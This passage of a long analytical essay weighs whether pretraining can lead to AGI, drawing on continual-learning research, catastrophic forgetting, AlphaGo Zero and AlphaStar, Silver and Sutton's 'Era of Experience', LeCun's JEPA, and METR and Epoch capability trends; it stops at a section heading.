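In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate learners doesn't give it their ability to learn. This objection would hold even if agents always found the right note.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, starting with random weights and improving over a million rounds of practice. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process and then freeze the transformer's weights. It may predict very well how the program plays at any stage covered in its training. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to compute what many further updates do to the program's weights while its own weights stay the same. Byrnes thinks the only practical way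 to find out what a million updates do is to carry them out. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the program's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can only learn whatever fixed computation comes closest.

Byrnes thinks LLMs have the same problem imitating people. An LLM can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics, but not the years-long process of Joe building a field that isn't in its training data. Byrnes also argues that no set of scratchpads would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old world expert. He therefore rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that longer context windows might be enough.

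Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asking questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. Each sentence in such a book connects concepts that the model doesn't have, and it has to make sense of them anew for every token it writes. A student would also struggle at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could read the same page easily.

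The best reply, from a commenter called Alex, is that a model can make an insight available to all its layers by writing it down. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If the model's top layers work out what a matrix is, its bottom layers can't use that insight when they process the next token. But if the model writes the insight down, it reads its own explanation from the bottom layer up, and the stored results are available for every later token, much as updated weights would be. RL could reward a model for writing the explanations that work especially well for it.

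Byrnes answered that a model's own explanation is no different from another textbook. He argued that if understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than the network has layers, no text in the context window can overcome that limit. Alex thought a text that would let a near-future model understand them might well exist, and added that automating AI research may not require concepts as new as linear algebra was.

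Nobody has tested this properly. Astra's shorthand is weak evidence for Alex's view, since the model invented a notation and could then use it, but the notation described positions, lengths and turns, which are hardly new concepts. Researchers could run a better test by giving a model like talkie a textbook in a field that began after 1930 and seeing how much it can learn from it. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, but failure would be weak evidence for it if the model were as small as talkie.

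Even if Byrnes is right, his argument is less about imitation than its title suggests. As another commenter pointed out, the limit on successive steps comes from the transformer and would apply equally to a frozen transformer trained by RL. The argument also doesn't cover systems in which ordinary code collects a model's experience and updates its weights. His post leaves open whether such a system could work, but he says in the comments that he doesn't expect LLMs to get new concepts into their own weights by training on their own output. If he is right about notes, whether LLMs can keep learning after training depends largely on whether these weight updates work.

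### Why new training damages old skills

The main obstacle to updating weights during use is catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. When a network trains on something new, it often loses what it learned before.

A network with two weights can show why training on new data can make a network worse at what it learned before. Suppose it estimates delivery times as u days for any parcel, plus v days if the parcel is going abroad. It has learned u = 2 and v = 3, so it correctly predicts 2 days for domestic parcels and 5 for parcels going abroad. Then domestic deliveries slow to 4 days, and the network trains only on domestic parcels. Training raises u to 4 but leaves v unchanged, because domestic parcels don't use it. The network now predicts 7 days for parcels going abroad, which still take 5. Setting u = 4 and v = 1 would have fit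 both delivery times, but nothing in the new training data would have lowered v.

Sutton gave Patel this as an example of his complaint that gradient descent doesn't make networks generalise well.

In the example, mixing some foreign parcels into the new training, which researchers call replay, would fix the problem. Another remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but it worked worse than ordinary fine-tuning in robot experiments that *Physical AI* cites. A third freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, usually with a method called LoRA. Networks trained this way forget less but also learn less, according to *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users' feedback. The study combined LoRA with replay of recent lessons, but the model still forgot when the lessons covered its skills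 unevenly, as real work nearly always does.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measures both the benefit and the drawback of replay. Its model learned six tasks in sequence through successive weight updates. Five updates after learning the first task, the model retained 19.3 percent of it without replay and 84.8 percent with replay. But with replay, the amount it learned from each new task fell by about half over the series, from 0.76 to 0.38 on the paper's scale in one run and from 0.82 to 0.45 in another.

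### Models that write their own lessons

Patel has suggested that developers could make fine-tuning a tool the model can call, as it now calls a search engine. RL would then reward the model for teaching itself whatever it needs to solve problems too long for its context window. He is unsure how well this would work, but he wouldn't be surprised if it came close to continual learning.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had already built something similar, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a passage of text and had it write out the passage's implications. After fine-tuning the model on both, they asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then used RL to reward the model for writing the implications that led to the most correct answers. In a second version of the test, the model learned 200 passages in a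 single round of training.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own implications, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and its own implications, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage alone. This fits what Patel heard from researchers, that simply fine-tuning a model on everything it observes works badly. The model learned much more from text it had written about the passage, and RL made that text more useful. Still, it got more than half the questions wrong on passages it could understand easily when they were in its context window.

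Zweiger and colleagues also tried test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights for one problem and then normally discards the change. They used visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and let the model choose the training settings. After RL, 72.5 percent of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20 percent before RL. Without any weight change, the model solved none of the puzzles. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the team had picked puzzles that a small model could solve with the right settings.

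These tests don't yet show lasting learning. *Physical AI* sensibly requires that the same system learn one thing after another and that researchers retest what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues tried this, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones, though it didn't collapse. They hadn't trained it to retain what it learned, and they suggest penalising forgetting in the reward.

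Another problem with Patel's version is that the model would have to judge for itself what is worth learning. In the MIT experiments, every passage came with questions that showed whether the model had learned it, but emails at work don't come with such questions. The model could write its own, as Zweiger and colleagues propose, but it would have to guess what it will be asked months later. Their method is also slow, since testing one update takes 30 to 45 seconds. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, which a commenter raised in reply to Byrnes, avoids the wait by training a second network to produce the weight change directly from a document.

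In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model received its weights, some graded answers to mathematics problems and a workspace for testing changes. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, but it withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

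*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on recent research of this kind, argues that if the techniques scale, continual learning through weight updates may be closer than people assume. The experiments above give only modest support for that, because they used models much smaller than the leading ones and taught them at most a few hundred lessons. No one knows whether new learning would disrupt existing skills less in larger networks, which have more room for separate skills.

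Businesses may not need a model that learns from moment to moment. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory collects feedback on how an openly available model performs at a company and periodically retrains the model on that feedback, with people in control. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey. A model retrained every night on the day's work, with the day's events kept in its context until then, could pick up a firm's habits much as Sutton's new employee does. It would have to keep learning for years, however, and the model in *In-Cell Learning* had lost half its capacity for new material after six tasks.

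## Learning without human data

If a model could keep learning during use, what it learned from experience might eventually matter more than its pretraining, and developers might then skip pretraining altogether. The best evidence that a machine can do without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It never saw a human game, yet it became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started by imitating people. Defenders of pretraining can still cite AlphaGo, because it became better than any human player despite starting from imitation.

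### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the original AlphaGo worked. A policy network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. A search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

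In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked so odd that some observers suspected a bug. Thore Graepel, who helped build AlphaGo, explains the move in an essay summarised in 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). The policy network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a professional would play it, but the search found that it led to a better position. AlphaGo began with imitation, but imitation alone would almost never have produced this move.

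Graepel thinks LLMs lack what made this possible. He argues that a model that reasons before it answers is still predicting tokens, and has no separate search that records which possibilities it has considered and how good they look. LeCun endorsed the essay. David Duvenaud, who also worked on talkie, replied that Graepel's complaints apply to people too. Graepel said that people reason well once they have pen, paper and the scientific method, and Duvenaud answered that similar tools should then be enough for LLMs. In mathematics, Lean already gives a model an outside check on its reasoning, so Graepel's argument is more convincing for subjects without such a check.

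### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero starts with a network whose weights are random. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1, its estimate of the result. The program then plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and at every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √(visits to this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

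Q is the average estimate for the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has seldom tried. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

Training then reduces this loss for each position:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + a small penalty on large weights

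π is the share of simulations that went through each move. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the search visits the first 400 times and the second 1,200 times. The targets are 0.25 and 0.75, so training makes the second move more probable. If v is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is 0.64 and the second is about 0.81.

The second term is the loss used in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of human ones. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates an improved version of itself. Because the search uses the network, a better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy, whereas a fixed collection of human games doesn't improve as the network does.

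The program also has to try moves it currently rates poorly. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get a bonus of only 0.004c after 1,600 visits to the position, too little to matter. At the start of each search during self-play, the program therefore replaces a quarter of each move's probability with random noise. If that move's share of the noise is 0.2, its probability rises to about 0.05 and its bonus to 2c, so the search will try it.

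After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master, until then the strongest Go program, 89 games to 11.

| Program | Began with human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
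| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

(A player rated 200 points above another should win about three games in four.)

### How much the human games held AlphaGo back

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes separately, each added about 600 Elo points. Much of the gap between the two programs may therefore have nothing to do with human games.

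For comparison, the team also trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves from a Go server. It got 60.4 percent of them right, a record at the time. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting what professionals would play. The team did not then train this network through self-play, so its defeat shows that imitation alone is insufficient, but doesn't show that imitation is a bad way to start.

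In Go, starting from human games didn't prevent AlphaGo Master from reaching superhuman play. Master used the same architecture and RL method as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind had first trained it on human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by a margin that matches the 327-point gap in their ratings. Master also used some hand-designed inputs and fast simulated games that AlphaGo Zero did without, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the human games.

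Go therefore supports two of the four claims behind calling pretraining a dead end. Imitation alone was insufficient, and a system trained without human data later replaced the one that had used it. But the claim that human data is the wrong place to start is false for Go. If AGI followed the same course, Patel would be right about the first system to reach it, and Sutton would be right about the systems that came after.

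### The same method in chess and shogi

DeepMind then removed the parts specific to Go, such as the use of the board's symmetry, and called the result AlphaZero. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports AlphaZero's matches against the leading programs.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
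| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | 9 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | Won 91.2% | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | Won 61% | 13 days |

AlphaZero's training took more computation than the hours suggest, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is more than five years on one. Still, AlphaZero received no human games and none of the chess knowledge that experts had built into Stockfish. It also examined far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million.

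AlphaZero is general in a different way from an LLM. The same learning method worked for each game, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A single LLM can write a contract and then fix a program, though not always well.

### What the games supplied

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go. The program used them to avoid illegal moves and to determine what position would follow each move, when a game was over and who had won. It could therefore try thousands of continuations in its search without consequences. Few people who work in a hospital or an office can test their decisions this way.

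Sutton told Patel that an agent needs four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a way of perceiving its situation, and a transition model that predicts what its actions will do. AlphaGo Zero learned the policy and the value function. But it was given the rules of Go, which served as a perfect transition model, and perception was easy because the whole position was always in view.

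Self-play also makes it easier to start RL without a good initial model, because training doesn't have to wait for a first success. Even when two random players play Go, one of them wins, so the network can learn from the first game. Because both sides improve together, the result stays hard to predict and therefore informative.

The search also gives the network far more feedback than the game's result does. A 200-move game gives the network 200 sets of target probabilities, one for each position, so Karpathy's complaint that RL sucks supervision through a straw hardly applies here. Even with these advantages, AlphaGo Zero learned slowly by human standards. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 1,300 years.

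### Why AlphaStar began with human replays

StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, was much harder to learn without human data. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it. At each step AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions, while a Go player has at most 362, including a pass. A game takes thousands of actions, and much of what the opponent does is hidden. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that, unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar didn't plan ahead by searching.

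DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the data consisted of 971,000 replays from players in the top 22 percent. Imitation alone produced an agent rated above 84 percent of human players. DeepMind then trained its agents with RL for 44 days in a league, where they played one another and earlier versions of themselves. The league was necessary because ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies when one beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of players but did not dominate the best professionals as AlphaGo did.

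Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much each use of human data contributed.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play during RL | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies also used to guide RL | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores zero and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. The agent trained without human data would therefore win only about one game in six against the "very easy" opponent.

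In the middle rows, RL after imitation added only 84 points when nothing kept the agent close to human play. The large gains came when DeepMind kept using human data throughout RL, by penalising the agent for departing from human play and rewarding it for following strategies sampled from human games. The human data gave AlphaStar a starting point and also guided which strategies it practised.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will handle them badly and lose more often. If its ground attacks win 50 percent of games and its air attacks win 10 percent, RL will make air attacks rarer, even if they would win 70 percent after enough practice. The agent then never gets that practice. Rewarding it for following a human strategy that uses aircraft keeps it trying for long enough to get good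 at the strategy.

The experiment doesn't prove that StarCraft requires human data. It used one map, one pairing of the game's factions and 10 billion steps of training, and a longer run from scratch might have found better strategies. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game with hidden information and long matches, did learn through self-play without imitating human replays. But OpenAI still guided the program's exploration by rewarding it for intermediate achievements as well as for winning, and also limited the choice of characters.

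Self-play has also produced very strong programs for games with hidden information, such as poker and Stratego, so hidden information doesn't explain the difference either. In Generals.io, a strategy game with a partly hidden map, a self-play agent won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

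The size of the action space, the delay before a reward and the difficulty of exploration explain more, and they make one another worse. A program can try every action if there are only a few, even when the reward comes late, and it can quickly discard most bad actions if rewards come soon. In StarCraft, the program must choose among an enormous number of actions, and a good strategy may do worse than a bad one until the program has practised it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) similarly suggests that Go's simple moves and clear wins or losses may make training easier.

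Most of the work people would want an AGI to do is more like StarCraft than Go in all three respects, and unlike StarCraft, it usually has no simulator or clear winner.

### The "Era of Experience"

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from scratch has mostly worked in games, and that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. Training on human data then produced much more general systems, but these no longer discovered their own knowledge. They propose combining the breadth of LLMs with the self-discovery of AlphaZero by building agents with four features.

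- *Streams of experience:* the agent learns over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- *Actions and observations in the world:* it runs programs, reads sensors or controls laboratory equipment, as well as exchanging text with people.
- *Rewards from results:* measurements of what happened replace a person's opinion of what the agent proposes.
- *Planning based on experience:* the agent reasons in whatever way works, not necessarily in human language, and predicts the consequences of its actions with a world model.

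Move 37 illustrates their argument about rewards. An expert who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it, and an agent trained on such judgements would have learned never to play it. Winning the game is a better standard because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the move.

Outside games, someone has to choose a standard of success. Silver and Sutton suggest that a fitness assistant could use a person's heart rate, sleep and step count, and that a language tutor could use exam results. A network would combine such signals according to what the user wants, and the user's feedback would correct the network when it rewards the wrong thing. This would help, but a tutor can raise exam results by drilling a pupil on past papers, and she may not notice for years that she can't hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee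 the right goals.

Gathering experience in the world is also slow. It may take three months to see whether a fitness assistant's advice worked. A million users would produce a million results in that time, but AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games in three days, and its mistakes harmed no one. Silver and Sutton mention drug trials as an example of experience that nobody can speed up, and describe the delay as a natural brake on AI progress.

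The essay is less hostile to pretraining than Sutton's remarks to Patel. It makes the insufficiency claim, that imitation "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. It proposes building on today's technology and suggests that an agent could use an LLM within its planning. One of its main examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with a pretrained language model and about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker. The number of new proofs is a good argument for learning from experience, but AlphaProof also learned from human data.

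### LeCun's alternative still uses pretraining

A world model is also central to LeCun's plan, but he wants to learn it largely from recordings. His design is called JEPA, short for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. One network, the encoder, turns what a camera sees into a list of numbers that describes the scene. Another network, the predictor, takes those numbers and tries to predict the ones for a hidden or later part of the recording. If the model also receives an action, the error is

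‖predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(later)‖²

JEPA has to predict only the information its encoder keeps, whereas a model that generates video has to predict every pixel. JEPA can therefore ignore unpredictable details, like the droplets from LeCun's smashed bottle.

This freedom means the encoder can describe every scene with the same row of zeros. The predictor is then always right and the error is zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need a safeguard, such as a penalty when the descriptions of different scenes are too alike. Text prediction doesn't have this weakness, because the next token is fixed in advance and the network can't simplify it.

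JEPA learns mostly as an LLM does, by making predictions about a large body of data that it had no part in producing. Transformer describes this part of LeCun's design as passively taking in sights, sounds and words, while a second system acts and learns from the consequences. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a version of the model, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. LeCun is therefore rejecting text as the main source of data and the exact prediction of raw data as the training task, but not pretraining itself. Sutton's objection to learning from recordings of others would apply to his approach too.

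The results so far are promising but limited. On command, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 could move objects it had never seen. *Transformer* cautions that trying out actions in a learned world model currently works only for fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, wants to extend the method to abstract planning, such as working out the steps for entering a new market.

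### What else has worked by late 2026

Researchers have had some success at replacing the perfect simulator with a learned one. DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while searching with a model it had learned from play instead of the games' rules. DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples by practising largely inside its own model of the game. So an agent can learn Sutton's transition model for itself. But both programs learned it from games they could play as often as needed. DreamerV3 also got a reward for each of the 12 steps in the sequence of tools and materials leading to a diamond.

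Other researchers are trying to give language models something like self-play's evenly matched opponent. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, and running the code provides the right answers. The model gets a larger reward for inventing problems that it can solve only occasionally. A problem solved in 2 of 8 attempts gets a reward of 0.75, while a problem solved every time or never gets zero. The problems therefore get harder as the model improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent got stronger.

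The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers to the data used for RL. The method starts with Qwen models pretrained on a lot of code, and without that pretraining they would almost never propose a program that runs. Absolute Zero therefore doesn't test whether a model can do without human text, but it may reduce the need for people to write practice problems, which was part of Sutton's complaint about current RL.

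Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, so it has the resources to test this. By late 2026, it had recruited prominent researchers and arranged for a large supply of chips, but had not publicly shown an agent that outsiders could compare with an LLM. After only a few months, the lack of a public agent is weak evidence against the approach.

Learning from experience doesn't automatically make a system general, either. *Transformer* gives the example of Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, equivalent to hundreds of human lifetimes behind the wheel, but can only drive. LLMs became general because their training text covers thousands of subjects. A system that learned only from experience would need an equally varied set of tasks, and nobody has built one.

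So no system has yet started with random weights, learned without human data and become able to do a broad range of cognitive work. A more modest result would still be informative. Researchers could train one network from scratch in hundreds of games and pieces of software, then test whether it learns an unfamiliar one faster than a network trained on that one alone. AlphaZero doesn't pass this test, because it has to start from scratch for each new game.

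## What the record and the forecasts say about the route

Every AI system with broad abilities today started with pretraining, so recent progress has come from pretrained models that developers then trained in other ways. Progress has been faster than most sceptics expected, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to pretraining, as with the solutions to open problems.

### What a trend can show about a method

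Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points on some index in a year. The developer may have pretrained a larger network, given it ten times as much RL, let it reason for longer and connected it to better tools. The total gain would look the same whether pretraining contributed 10 points or 2. Separating the effects of these changes requires a comparison in which only one of them varies.

A trend is also poor evidence about where progress will stop. Suppose the length of task that models can complete has been doubling steadily, and will eventually level off at a ceiling of K hours. A standard S-shaped curve gives

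length = K × E / (K + E)

where E is the length that steady doubling alone would produce. When E is 1 hour, a ceiling of 100 hours gives a length of 0.99 hours, and a ceiling of 10,000 hours gives 0.9999. No test could tell these apart. When E reaches 100 hours, the lengths are 50 and 99. A rising curve can therefore refute the claim that a method has already stalled, but not the claim that it will stall before AGI.

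### How long a task models can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than the time a model spends on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

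*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for the main models up to February 2026. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released or measured | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
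| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, so the test can't distinguish a model that handles two-day tasks from one that handles two-week tasks. METR now calls any value above 16 hours unreliable, and as of August 2026 it had not added any newer models to its chart.

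The speed of the trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its old set of tasks and 89 days on a new set. These correspond to growth of about 10-fold and 17-fold a year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. The data support him on this point. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the odds of success fall smoothly with the logarithm of task length, these figures imply a horizon of about 2 minutes at 95 percent, though METR has too few short tasks to measure that directly. But METR also finds that the 50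 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so low reliability at one moment doesn't mean reliability has stopped improving.

A more serious limitation is that the tasks resemble the ones developers use to train models with RL. They are self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Some of the growth since 2024 may therefore not carry over to work that is hard to check.

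### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, shows a similar speed-up. It combines scores from over three dozen benchmarks, at least four per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

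The timing suggests, though imperfectly, that RL caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's best fit across all models puts the change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October 2024. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

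Individual models in Epoch AI's table allow a better comparison, because some of them differ mainly in one respect.

| Earlier model → later model | Main difference | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training on the same base model | 133.1 → 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning training | 135.2 → 136.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) → GPT-4.5 | Much more pretraining | 129.4 → 137.6 | 8.3 |

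DeepSeek gained about as much from a few weeks of further training as the best models without reasoning gained in a year. GPT-4.5 also gained a lot from a larger pretraining run, though some of its improvement over GPT-4o may come from newer data and better methods. The scores also have margins of error of several points. Still, the results fit the view that pretraining and further training both contribute, and that developers now get the best results by combining them.

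A newer test comes closer to isolating what is in the network itself by measuring time horizons for models that must answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. This removes much of what RL taught them to do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The result fits OpenAI's report that its base models improved sharply in 2026, but RL also changes the weights, so better pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

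Progress at Anthropic has sped up again since then. METR examined the company's internal data and reported in November 2026 that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributes most of the speedup to AI systems that help with the research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, so readers can't tell whether the help went mainly into pretraining or RL. METR also cautions that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

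A rising index can also hide a weakness that matters a great deal for AGI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and concluded that the models struggle to learn from experience.

### Sceptics' predictions that came due

Few sceptics have made predictions with dates or numbers. Patel (2023) wrote some for them in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024 and said no realistic improvement in data efficiency would make up the shortfall. But developers kept improving their base models for at least two more years.

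The sceptic also extrapolated from scaling laws that a model would need 10³⁵ operations of training to write a convincing scientific paper. The largest runs of 2026 probably used around 10²⁷, a hundred-millionth as much, and by then models were writing mathematics that sometimes passed expert review. The estimate was badly wrong as a forecast about AI, but it assumed that developers would only scale up pretraining. It could still be roughly right for pretraining alone, because the models writing this mathematics had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

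Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" argued that scaling would bring diminishing returns and that problems with truth, generalisation and reasoning would persist in larger models. He pointed back to that essay in late 2025, in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, and considered himself vindicated when Sutskever said similar things.

The scaling law already implied diminishing returns, so they were a safe prediction. The prediction about reasoning has held up much less well, because a pretrained model has now settled conjectures that had been open for decades. Marcus credits recent gains largely to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verification, and counts them as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. These tools help a great deal, but Lean, for example, only checks proofs that something else has to find.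 Marcus is also arguing against pure scaling, so even if he is right about the tools, his argument supports the view that pretraining alone is not enough and leaves open whether it is the wrong place to start.

François Chollet's benchmarks gave sceptics a sharper test. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised knowledge would help little. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of them. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent, and 88 percent with far more computation.

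ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, did not stay difficult for much longer. The released version of o3 scored about 3 percent on it in May 2025, and by July 2026 the best models scored above 90 percent.

Chollet accepted the first jump as a real breakthrough. In his account, nobody could have obtained o3's result by spending more computation on GPT-4. He thought the new model adapted to unfamiliar puzzles by searching through possible chains of reasoning, with the neural network guiding the search. On this account he was right that larger models of the old kind would not solve his puzzles. Anyone who took the low scores to mean that no system built on an LLM could solve them was wrong. (High scores can also come from practice on similar puzzles, which is one reason for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.)

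Other warnings can't be checked this way. In June 2026, LeCun said that AI laboratories would have to raise prices or cut costs, or "there's going to be a big bubble explosion", according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). He gave no date for the crash, and a crash wouldn't show that the technology was a dead end, since investors can lose money on technology that works.

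### Optimists' predictions that came due

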